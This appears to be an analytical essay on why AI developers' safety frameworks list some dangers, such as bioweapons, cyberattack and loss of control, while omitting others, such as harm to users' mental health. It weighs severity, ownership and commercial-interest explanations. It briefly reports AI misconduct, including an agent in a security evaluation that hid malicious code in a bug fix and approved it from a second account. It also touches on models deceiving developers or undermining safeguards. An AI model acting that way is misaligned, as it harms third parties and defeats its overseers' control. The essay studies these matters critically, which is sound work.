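A better reason to treat the two cases differently is how much worse each could get. OpenAI estimates that a newly designed pathogen could cause millions of deaths. The number of users vulnerable to a chatbot's encouragement is large but has a limit. Anthropic's definition fits this reasoning. Neither set of 5,000 deaths would clearly threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, but chemical and biological weapons can kill far more people. Under the single-incident figure in OpenAI's governance framework, by contrast, an attack that killed 51 people would qualify, but no number of separate suicides would.

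### Whether "safety" has become too broad

Part of the case for short lists concerns the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that its meaning has expanded. They take the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who showed how words for harm come to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child, but now also covers unintentional acts, shunning at work and abuse online.

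Fearnley and Habli start from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that "safety" in AI has expanded to include milder harms, such as lower emotional wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a declaration at the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to deal with discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs.

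A safety team responsible for everything may do none of it well. Broad definitions of safety can also help companies mislead people. Fearnley and Habli describe "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. A short list of named dangers makes this harder, because outsiders can check each item.

The paper supports having a boundary more than it supports the one the companies drew. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the expansion has been good or bad overall, and they warn that too narrow a definition would miss real harms. They consider the risk of losing control of a superintelligent AI a product of concept creep, yet several frameworks include it. A company that left out chatbot-related suicides because "safety" had grown too broad would be excluding a harm covered by the older engineering definition, which included death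 and severe psychological injury.

### Where measurability comes from

Whether a company can measure a danger depends partly on how much work people have already done on it. Biosecurity specialists wrote OpenAI's biological tests, which follow five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. These specialists had careers in the field before AI companies needed their help. OpenAI asks whether it "can construct or adopt" a test, so its answer will partly reflect what it and others have already paid for.

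This may be circular, since a company leaves a harm out because there is no good test for it, and there is no good test because nobody had a duty to fund one. If risk owners usually pay for tests, then ownership affects the lists partly through measurability, and the two views don't really conflict.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach shows how quickly a company can extend its monitoring when it has a pressing reason. According to OpenAI, it had not previously monitored every training run in which a model used tools. Within weeks, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs with tools, for models above a certain level of ability. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The work protected outside systems and OpenAI's own, so it does not show that the company would devote as much computing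 power to detecting harm to users.

Testing also needs staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Losing such a team would make the dangers harder to measure but would not reduce them.

Automated research fits poorly with the idea that risks are easy to measure because outside owners have made them so. Anthropic worries about AI that could take over the work of top research teams in energy, robotics, weapons development or AI itself. For now it tests only for automated AI research, and it says this is partly because AI research is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. Anthropic needed no outside owner to make the measurement easy, because it can compare its models with its own staff. One version of its threshold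 is whether the models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic has other reasons for its choice, including that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

Nuclear weapons have some of the strongest owners of any danger, including regulators, weapons laboratories and treaty inspectors, and few dangers are more severe. Yet in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to its research categories. It explained that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons without access to classified information. The owners' secrecy therefore made the danger harder for a company to measure. OpenAI also mentioned legal controls and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Those controls are largely the owners' work, which suggests that a very effective owner may reduce an AI company's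 need to track a risk. OpenAI still tests whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons.

### Harms that resist measurement

Defenders of the severity view can reply that some harms would be hard to measure whoever was responsible for them. Fearnley and Habli note that current laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it very difficult to establish which risks cause it. A user's breakdown may follow months of conversation and depend on their medical history, friendships and sleep. It would be unethical to randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that encourages despair. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of assessing harmful manipulation, and that monitoring after release may deal with the problem better than testing before it.

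These difficulties are real, but some of them depend on who is responsible. Legislators and regulators could supply the missing legal definition. Biologists cannot release a pathogen to count the deaths either, so they accept imperfect substitutes, such as testing whether a model can solve common laboratory problems. Researchers with no formal responsibility for chatbot users have begun to develop substitutes for measuring psychological harm as well. Fearnley and Habli cite Qiu and colleagues, who found that mental states worsened in over a third of cases after regular use of character-based chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a mental health benchmark. It is uncertain how well such tests predict real breakdowns.

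A threshold doesn't have to depend on a test before release, either. One version of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement is what it calls a lagging indicator, which a model reaches by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI could set a similar threshold for harm to users, such as a certain rate of conversations that show signs of delusion, and promise to withdraw or retrain the model if the rate went above it. Psychological harm is hard to test for in advance, which explains why companies have no capability threshold for it but doesn't explain why they have no threshold at all.

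Companies also list some dangers that they cannot yet measure well. The Frontier Model Forum says that there are no established methods for assessing risks from autonomous AI behaviour, yet it includes them among the areas where consensus is emerging. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory and sets none for harmful manipulation. Measurability may have more influence on whether a company sets a precise threshold or only promises further research than on whether it lists a danger.

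## The view that those who write the frameworks choose the risks that suit them

Many critics think the lists are short because the companies wrote them. A developer that writes its own list can include dangers from terrorists or future machines and leave out harms from the product it already sells. Much of the theory behind this view comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote about pollution and nuclear power in the 1980s.

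### Everyone involved, nobody liable

Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, asked who was to blame for farm chemicals in the soil. Farmers spread them, but European farm policy pressed farmers to overproduce, and the fertiliser industry depended on that overproduction. Officials could have banned or restricted the toxic products long before, but they kept licensing them with the support of scientists. But neither the officials nor the scientists farmed the land. Everyone had contributed, so each could blame someone else.

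In the 2009 article *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck calls this pattern "organized irresponsibility". Businesses, politicians and scientists all have duties, but these are so scattered that nobody has to answer for the overall result. Beck's other examples include global financial markets, which no participant is powerful enough to control.

So far this resembles the ownership view, since a harm without an owner goes unmanaged. But Beck adds that the arrangement benefits some people at the expense of others. Some people take risks, define them and profit from them, while others live with the consequences and have no say. He called the rules and institutions that settle what counts as a risk the "relations of definition", by analogy with Karl Marx's relations of production. Beck, in *World at Risk*, a lecture from 2008, breaks them down into four groups of questions:

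1. Who determines that a product is dangerous, and who is responsible for it?
2. Who decides when one thing has caused another, and who can demand information from whom?
3. What counts as proof when all the available knowledge is uncertain?
4. Who decides on compensation for the people harmed?

A chatbot's developer largely controls the answers to the first three questions, because it writes the list of dangers, keeps the conversation records and designs most of the tests. Only the fourth regularly goes to an outsider, usually a court.

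The choice of evidence can hide a harm even when no one lies. Beck quotes a West German expert council which reported in 1985 that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". In its next sentence, the council mentioned dangerous concentrations in some children who lived near industrial plants. Averages could mislead people about chatbots in the same way. If a chatbot had 700 million users and harmed one in a thousand, it would harm 700,000 people even though the average user would be fine.

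Beck also noticed that people defend themselves by redefining risks. Companies had nothing to explain while foresters blamed dying forests on bark beetles or squirrels, but car makers and power companies had to defend themselves once people blamed industrial pollution. An industry can also make its own hazard look smaller by drawing attention to somebody else's, as when talk of climate change makes nuclear power seem safer. The bookseller Woodslane, summarising another of Beck's books, attributes to him the stronger claim that vested interests emphasise "mega-risks" to keep containable risks hidden. Critics of safety frameworks now make almost the same accusation against AI companies.

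### Safety on whose terms

In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the article "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. They argued that, without restraints, people use advanced technology to gain money and influence even where this harms democracy, social justice or human rights, and that AI safety has to cover these harms too.

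Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), who work mainly in safety engineering and philosophy at the University of York, quote this argument in *Risk of What?* but accept only part of the conclusion. They would extend safety to psychological harm but not to systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy, because engineers' methods for identifying and evaluating risks could not handle so wide a scope. They also explain that engineers traditionally considered only physical harm because it is easier to observe and measure and is politically uncontroversial. None of these reasons depends on anyone's profits, so self-interest is not needed to explain why frameworks omit damage to democracy. But Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues would include a chatbot user's breakdown, which most frameworks also omit.

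*The Conscience Fallacy*, the 2026 paper that objects to companies judging their own safeguards, bases its case on the difference between safety and security. Under an international standard, a product is safe if it poses no risk that society finds intolerable. In computing, security usually means enforcing a policy that the system's owner wrote. The paper classes the frameworks as security because the developer sets limits and then checks that the model stays within them. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides which levels are acceptable.

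This view somewhat understates the part outsiders play. The paper itself mentions that Meta invites external specialists to the workshops where it identifies new catastrophic outcomes, and that independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The view also leaves open how well the safeguards work, since a company could choose which risks to cover for selfish reasons and still prevent a bioweapons attack.

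### What companies and universities study

There are only a dozen or so frameworks but thousands of research papers, so counting the papers gives a better idea of what companies pay attention to. The counts can show whether companies neglect harms from their own products, and whether researchers with nothing to sell neglect them less, but they don't show why a company listed a risk.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, the team identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, 383 of them corporate and 795 academic, and sorted these into eight subject areas. When a paper had authors at several institutions, each institution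 got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Academics had come to do almost all the work on ethics and bias. The team also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes problems that arise once people use a system, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, hallucinations and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers dealt with any of these.

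If commercial interest were the main reason for the gap, we would expect academics to study these problems far more than companies do, but the figure for universities was 6 per cent. Critics answer that academics lack the necessary data. As Strauss and colleagues point out, only the companies have the conversation logs, the internal incident reports and the data on how behaviour varies between groups of users. This is a good explanation for the lack of academic work on months-long conversations, but it is less convincing for hallucinations or medical advice, which anyone with a subscription can test.

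The study has other limits. Companies may have unpublished research on deployed products, and the team left out system cards, the reports that describe a model's tests at release. Alignment research can also reduce harm to users without mentioning them in an abstract. For instance, a method that reduces a model's tendency to please users might help a delusional user even if its inventors had another purpose.

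A newer count also covers company documents. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the reports and model cards for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for keywords on topics such as toxicity, cybersecurity, factual accuracy and addiction, then read the matching passages to check how the words were used. They ran a similar search on the titles and abstracts of papers at the main AI conferences, but there were too many to check by hand.

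They were particularly interested in two harms. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that people stop practising because an AI does the work, and addiction is compulsive use that continues despite the damage it does. In 2025, the conferences published more than 2,000 papers on safety, but only ten on any threat to users' thinking or mental health. Across all four years, the search found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. Company documents also gave these harms little attention.

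However, two of the best-covered areas were factual errors and discrimination, both problems with the product as sold. At the conferences, each attracted more papers than malicious use did, so companies and researchers don't simply prefer dangers that outsiders cause. If self-interest explains the pattern, it must be of a narrower kind. Fixing hallucinations makes a chatbot more useful and easier to trust, but fixing overuse means persuading customers to use it less. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies have no clear incentive to do that, and their proposed remedies include enforced time limits, which would reduce traffic.

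The narrower version is more plausible, but Chalkidis and Søgaard also need the other two views to explain the pattern they found. They suggest five reasons for it, though they say the list rests heavily on their own perceptions: the need to comply with the law, commercial incentives, how easily people can identify a harm, the appeal of problems on which progress is likely, and industry's influence over academic research. The first is close to the ownership view, because regulators enforce the law against discrimination. The third and fourth belong mostly to the severity view, which emphasizes measurement. For example, toxic language shows up in a single reply, so it is easier to identify than dependence, which develops over many conversations.

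There is some early evidence of the neglected harms. In one study that Chalkidis and Søgaard review, doctors became worse at performing colonoscopies after continuous exposure to an AI assistant. In another, researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The second study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use it more. It also counts somewhat against the interest view, because OpenAI helped study a harm that its Preparedness Framework doesn't track.

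### Telling sincere commitments from borrowed language

The interest view can be true even if no one is cynical. People who write frameworks may choose risks that suit their employer because the choice seems natural to someone in their position. Organisational researchers explain how this happens with the theory of institutional logics. It holds that markets, professions, states, corporations and communities each have their own standards of what is rational and legitimate, and that people absorb these standards from the institutions they work in. A manager following a market logic might see long conversations as a sign of a successful product, while a psychiatrist might see them as a symptom.

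Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, apply the theory to AI developers. They treat the ranking of risks and harms as an organisational decision that outsiders can analyse, rather than as a neutral technical result. They distinguish between a hybrid logic, in which a second set of values influences decisions, and a hijacked one, in which the organisation adopts the language of those values without changing what it does. To tell them apart, an analyst asks whether the second set of values lasts, whether it affects core practices, and whether the organisation has a credible way to settle conflicts between the two sets of values.

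The analyst first has to set aside cases in which a law or procedure determined the choice. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear weapons as a main category is probably one of these, because the necessary information is classified, so it provides little evidence about OpenAI's motives.

Sarkar and Faik illustrate their method only with an invented case, a university that buys an AI tutor, so they do not judge any real company. Applying their questions to the frameworks gives mixed answers. Safety commitments have lasted, since companies have published and revised frameworks since 2023. They also affect core practices, since OpenAI now uses a good deal of computing power to monitor models during training. The third question is harder to answer from outside, because most companies promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level without saying how they would weigh the remaining danger against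 the cost of delaying a product. For harms that no framework lists, there may be no published procedure to examine.

### Dangers that invite regulation

Companies also list dangers for which they would be to blame, and this is the hardest fact for the interest view to explain. OpenAI studies whether its models might undermine the safeguards placed on them. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Several companies set thresholds for AI that automates AI research, which is what they are trying to build. A company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to say that its product might escape its control.

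Governments have since taken up the same concerns. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk, and Chinese national guidance from 2025 warned that future systems might compete with humanity for control. Many scientists outside AI companies also rank these dangers highly, so the companies did not invent the concern to suit themselves.

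One reply is that the regulation has been mild. As *The Conscience Fallacy* points out, California requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks they write themselves. The state penalises a company that fails to report a serious incident, but the law creates no new liability for harm that AI causes. A developer might well prefer this to a law that made it pay for users' breakdowns.

Critics can also argue that a focus on these dangers puts the blame on the machine. When people say that a model has "gone rogue", they treat it as responsible for the failure and pay less attention to those who trained it, configured it or gave it a goal. California's definition of a serious incident, for instance, includes a model deceiving its developer. The only human role it mentions is that of an evaluator trying to provoke the deception. *The Conscience Fallacy* compares this with the reverse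 case, where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that they barely controlled, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

These replies explain why a company might tolerate having loss of control on its list, but they don't show that it listed the danger for those reasons. A company that worried only about blame could have left the danger out. Blaming the machine also doesn't protect a developer very well. If a model escaped its developer's control, the public would probably blame the company that built it, especially if that company had predicted the escape in writing.

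The replies also make the interest view difficult to refute. If a company omits a danger, critics can say it is avoiding responsibility, and if it lists one, they can say it is managing its image. The solution is similar to the one for ownership. Before looking at the frameworks, a researcher would estimate how much revenue the developer would lose by addressing each harm, and then check whether companies omit harms that are expensive to address more often than cheaper ones of similar severity. Nobody seems to have done this. Until someone does, the interest view is more persuasive about what companies leave out, such as overuse, than about what they include.

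### Where interest and ownership predict different things

The most useful cases are harms that have a strong owner but an expensive remedy. The ownership view predicts that pressure from the owner will eventually get the harm onto the list, while the interest view predicts that the company will resist or deal with the harm somewhere less binding. Copyright is an example. Strauss and colleagues count nearly thirty copyright lawsuits against AI developers, and publishers and authors are organised, easy to identify and able to demand money from the developer itself. Yet frameworks don't usually list copyright among their risks. Both the interest view and the severity view predict this omission, the latter because infringement doesn't kill anyone.

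Harmful manipulation is a better test because it could plausibly do great damage, yet OpenAI covers it only in the governance framework it wrote to comply with the law. The ownership view explains why manipulation appeared once a regulator could ask about it, while the interest view explains why OpenAI kept it out of the Preparedness Framework and set no risk levels for it. OpenAI may also not yet know how to test for it.

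Differences between companies could also help distinguish the two views. Companies under the same laws face the same outside owners, so their lists should be similar if the ownership view is right, whereas the interest view predicts that the lists vary with what each company sells. A developer that sells mainly to businesses could set a threshold for emotional dependence without losing much business, while one that sells companionship could not. NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from chips, lists unlawful discrimination, while most developers of consumer chatbots don't. That fits the interest view, but it is only one company.

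The two views may also describe different stages of the same process. If Beck is right, harms often lack owners because the people who would have to pay have kept responsibility scattered. A company's interests would then help determine which harms get owners, and ownership would affect which harms the frameworks list. The views still differ on what happens after somebody appoints an owner. Suppose the companies gave the Attorneys General the named executives they asked for. If the ownership view is right, harms to distressed users would start to appear in frameworks within a few revisions. If the interest view is right, the executives would get a title and a small staff, but no power to delay a launch.

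## Do the listed risks match the risks that have owners?

The existing lists allow a rough comparison between harms that had owners and harms that didn't, although it is too early to know whether new executives would change what companies list. METR recorded which dangers each of the twelve published frameworks covered in December 2025. Several companies have since revised theirs, but METR's comparison is the best baseline because it covers all twelve at the same date.

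None of the twelve companies is Chinese. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed institute, published a framework in July 2025. The laboratory tested models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Most of these risks would be familiar to an American developer, even though the laboratory answers to different regulators.

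### Scoring eight harms

The scores in this table are original judgements, because no published source scores harms by ownership. They are based on applying the four tests to owners outside the AI companies, using the laws, posts and budgets that existed in August 2023, mostly in the United States. "Partly" means that several offices share the job or that their powers have large gaps. A proper test would require scoring the harms without knowing what the frameworks contain, which was not done here.

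| Harm | Named post | Duty | Resources | Exposed to sanction | Frameworks covering it, December 2025 | Main handling elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11: all but Naver | Security teams, account bans, restricted access |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 11: all but Cohere | Laboratory rules, export controls, treaties |
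| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | Secrecy laws, control of fissile material, inspections |
| Automated AI research | No | No | No | No | 6: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon | Very little |
| Loss of control | No | No | No | No | 5: Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Microsoft, xAI | Companies' own alignment research and monitoring |
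| Manipulation | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 2: Google DeepMind, NVIDIA | Usage rules, investigations of influence campaigns |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 1: Cohere | Criminal law, compulsory reporting, filters |
| Harm to users' mental health | No | No | No | Partly | None | Product safety teams, lawsuits |

Some entries depend on how one reads a company's wording. Cohere counts under cyberattack because it covers malware, and Microsoft counts twice because its "advanced autonomy" category includes automated AI research. Naver covers misuse in general and gives biochemical weapons as its example, so it may also mean to include cyberattacks.

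Meta and G42 have the shortest lists. Meta covers cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons, and G42 covers cyberattack and biological threats. xAI groups its risks under malicious use and loss of control. Only NVIDIA and Cohere include unlawful discrimination, and Cohere also includes insecure computer code. Cohere's inclusion of both fits the ownership view rather well, because its customers own these risks. They are mainly businesses, which have to answer for discriminatory decisions and security holes in their own products.

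Across all eight harms, however, the strength of a harm's owner only weakly predicts whether a framework lists it. The twelve frameworks list the three harms with the strongest owners (cyberattack, nuclear weapons and child sexual abuse material) 18 times out of a possible 36. They list the three with the weakest owners (automated AI research, loss of control and mental health) 11 times out of 36.

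Severity predicts which harms are listed much better. Five of the harms could plausibly kill thousands of people suddenly or irreversibly: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, automated AI research and loss of control. These five fill 39 of their 60 possible places on the lists, while the other three fill 3 of 36. Each of the five is on more lists than any of the other three, which would happen by chance about once in 56 times if severity were unrelated to listing.

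That figure overstates the support for the severity view, because the judgement of which harms are severe was also made after the lists. That judgement also relied on counting harm to users' mental health one person at a time. Adding together the deaths linked to that harm could move mental health into the severe group, and the split would no longer be clean.

Ownership still seems to make some difference among the five severe dangers. Cyberattack and the two weapons categories, which had at least partial owners, fill 28 of their 36 possible places, while automated AI research and loss of control fill 11 of 24. But people have studied weapons and hacking for much longer, so companies may list them more often because they are easier to describe and test.

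### Cyberattack in Anthropic's policy

Cyberattack should be the easiest case for the ownership view, yet none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy covers it. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers helping well-funded teams design new ones. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth covers automated research.

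*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that cyber operations were never a formal category in Anthropic's policy, although METR lists them among the dangers covered by version 2.2, which was in force in December 2025. Anthropic had them under "active assessment", studying them without committing itself to particular safeguards at a particular level of ability. There was therefore no threshold to remove when version 3.0 dropped them, along with radiological and nuclear weapons, in February 2026. Anthropic gave no explanation in the new policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

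The nearest thing to a reason is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month. Anthropic says it gives priority to dangers that are likely, could do great damage, and are clearly increased by AI. It gives less priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether a danger would give early warning. By these criteria, cyberattacks would rank below pandemics, because hackers attack constantly but have rarely killed many people, and their smaller attacks show defenders what to expect. Anthropic doesn't state this reasoning, though, and mentions cyberattacks in the appendix only as a subject for its threat intelligence researchers.

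Elsewhere, Anthropic treats cyberattack as potentially catastrophic. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for frontier developers on four kinds of catastrophic risk, including cyber risk. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with California's Senate Bill 53, covers cyber offence, the full range of CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers of ability. The Frontier Model Forum says that every member company has a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but Anthropic's only such framework is now the one it wrote to comply with the law.

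Anthropic responded firmly to cybersecurity risk even without a threshold for it. In the spring of 2026, it kept its Claude Mythos Preview model off general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy had not required this decision, and the model's system card lists cybersecurity tests separately from the tests connected with the policy. The company later released one model in two versions. It describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5.1 as the more permissive version for vetted users.

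OpenAI, which does have a cyber threshold, acted in much the same way. It slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Cyberattack also appears in Anthropic's risk assessments under another heading. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the second risk report, argues that cyber drove more of the changes in that report than any other subject, despite having no chapter or rating. The main cause of those changes was an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran one hacking challenge 122 times with normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets. In the most serious case, an AI agent offered an open-source project a bug fix with malicious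 code hidden inside, then used a second account to approve it.

Anthropic responded by raising its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The target's head of security would have called the same event an attempted cyberattack. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calls it odd to exclude cyber from the core threats, but accepts there is an argument that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own.

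The interest view suggests a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its policy to keep its freedom to decide what to do. It dropped them shortly before it announced a model that would have crossed almost any reasonable cyber threshold. Williams and Freund report that the company itself had noticed a perverse incentive in its old policy. Crossing a threshold triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. But Anthropic then restricted the new model anyway, and gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release.

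Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026 without adding cyber to the list. Under the ownership view, a harm with strong owners should have appeared there within a few revisions. Cyber's owners got a substantial response and a place in a legal document, but no threshold in the voluntary policy.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

Biological and chemical weapons appear on as many lists as cyberattack, although the owners of these risks are weaker. In 2023, American laboratories needed government approval to hold the most dangerous pathogens, and international inspectors checked for chemical weapons. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and American guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA was voluntary. Organizations also had no equivalent of the chief information security officer (CISO) for these risks. A hospital, for example, would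 have to treat the victims of a biological attack, but none of its staff had the job of preventing one.

The companies nevertheless describe this danger in very similar words, which METR quotes side by side. Anthropic's version 2.2 refers to a model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Microsoft refers to a "medium-skilled actor" with a similar education, OpenAI to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and G42 to someone with only introductory experience of biology. The companies may have listened to the same biosecurity specialists or copied one another.

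A company can list a risk without making anyone responsible for checking that the safeguards against it work. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block dangerous requests to its models. According to ai.rud.is, the blocking classifiers for biology were off from May 2025 until April 2026 for all the outside workers who give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges without them. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It disclosed the gap itself, but took eleven months to notice that a safeguard against one of its most prominent listed risks was missing.

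Nuclear weapons are a worse problem for the ownership view. Nuclear risks have owners as strong as any in the table, yet only six frameworks covered them in December 2025, and Anthropic's rewrite soon reduced that to five. OpenAI had already moved nuclear risks to its research categories. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, covers all CBRN risks, but the thresholds in its upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, so it gives no capability level at which a model's nuclear or radiological risks would cause concern. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for those risks and will consult national security bodies about how to assess them.

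Severity alone doesn't explain the different treatment of nuclear and biological weapons either. How much AI adds also matters. A model can explain how a nuclear bomb works, but it can't supply enriched uranium, and biological weapons have no equally scarce ingredient. This is the "net new" part of OpenAI's criteria, and it explains the difference better than ownership does.

### Automated AI research and loss of control

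Half of the frameworks cover automated AI research, which had no outside owner in August 2023 and was not on the first list. Anthropic's original policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running on other computers without human help. According to its version history and changelog, Anthropic reduced this in October 2024 to a checkpoint that only prompts further testing, and added a threshold for AI research. Its stated reason was that rapid advances in AI could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and it did not mention outside pressure.

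Measurability doesn't explain why the threshold has lasted, because a company that listed only what it could measure well would probably have dropped it. Anthropic split the threshold in two in March 2025, then merged the two parts in February 2026 into a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April it explained that "progress" meant progress in what AI can do, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July it revised the threshold again, partly to settle what would happen if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". By August, its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements in its models.

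Anthropic seems to have kept the threshold because it believes automated research could quickly bring on every other danger. That belief is a forecast, and there is no record of past disasters to check it against. The severity view therefore needs to count expected harm as well as observed harm, and people can disagree widely about how much harm to expect.

Anthropic's policy created an owner inside the company, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to develop or release models and monitors whether the policy has enough resources. The post meets the first two tests of ownership and, on paper, the third. It is less certain to meet the fourth, because the officer and the chief executive make the final decision together, then report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects much of the board. Anthropic created the post in the same policy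 as its first list of risks, so the post cannot explain the list's contents.

The terms for loss of control are even less settled. METR's comparison includes "misalignment" at Google DeepMind, "advanced autonomy" at Microsoft, "autonomous replication and adaptation" at Magic, and "loss of control" at Naver and xAI. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage" in 2026 and has since renamed it. By contrast, companies use the term "CBRN" almost uniformly, as the ownership view predicted for dangers with established owners.

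Legislators have begun to supply the missing definitions. OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control partly as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and that wording closely follows California's law.

### Child sexual abuse material and users' mental health

American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes the reports to the police. Services can be fined if they knowingly fail to report it. Few harms had clearer owners in 2023, even though services don't have to search for the material and the Center cannot order a company to redesign a product. Cohere's framework is the only one that covers child sexual abuse material.

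The severity view explains this omission most easily, because each case is terrible but none causes harm approaching the scale of thousands of deaths. The interest view explains it poorly, because AI companies ban this material and would lose little revenue by listing it, and the public would hardly object.

This harm may be left off frameworks partly because it already has an owner. A company with a legal duty to report this material gains little from adding a voluntary threshold. The same may be true of nuclear weapons. Cyberattack is different because the owners of that risk need the developer's help. If this explanation is right, strong owners can either get a harm onto a framework or keep it off, depending on whether existing law already sets out the developer's duties. The explanation fits all three cases, but that is weak evidence, because it is usually easy to find a rule that fits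 cases that are already known.

Harm to users' mental health is the only harm in the table that no framework covers. Anthropic says in the appendix to its February risk report that its Safeguards research covers child safety, suicide and self-harm, and "the encouragement of user delusions". Its Alignment research covers sycophancy. The company argues that focusing its policy on a few risks produces better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many.

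So Anthropic assigns child abuse material and delusions to the same research programme and leaves both out of its policy, although abuse material has powerful outside owners and delusions had almost none. Ownership made no difference to whether Anthropic listed them, but it matters a great deal outside the framework. A company that ignores abuse material may be breaking the law, while one that ignores a user's growing delusions has mainly risked being sued.

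### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought it back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four dangers: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. The persuasion category covered models that could write text persuasive enough to sway elections or control a public. In August 2024, after testing GPT-4o, OpenAI rated it a medium risk for persuasion, by a narrow margin. The model's political writing was no more persuasive than human writing overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

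In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The same revision introduced the five criteria for tracked categories. Persuasion fits them badly, because a false belief spreads gradually and people can often correct it. OpenAI had been testing its models for persuasion, so the lack of a test cannot be the whole reason for the removal.

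Some of the American offices that might have objected were already losing power when OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. That February, the Attorney General had disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and the federal cybersecurity agency had put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. We would expect this order of events if the ownership view were right.

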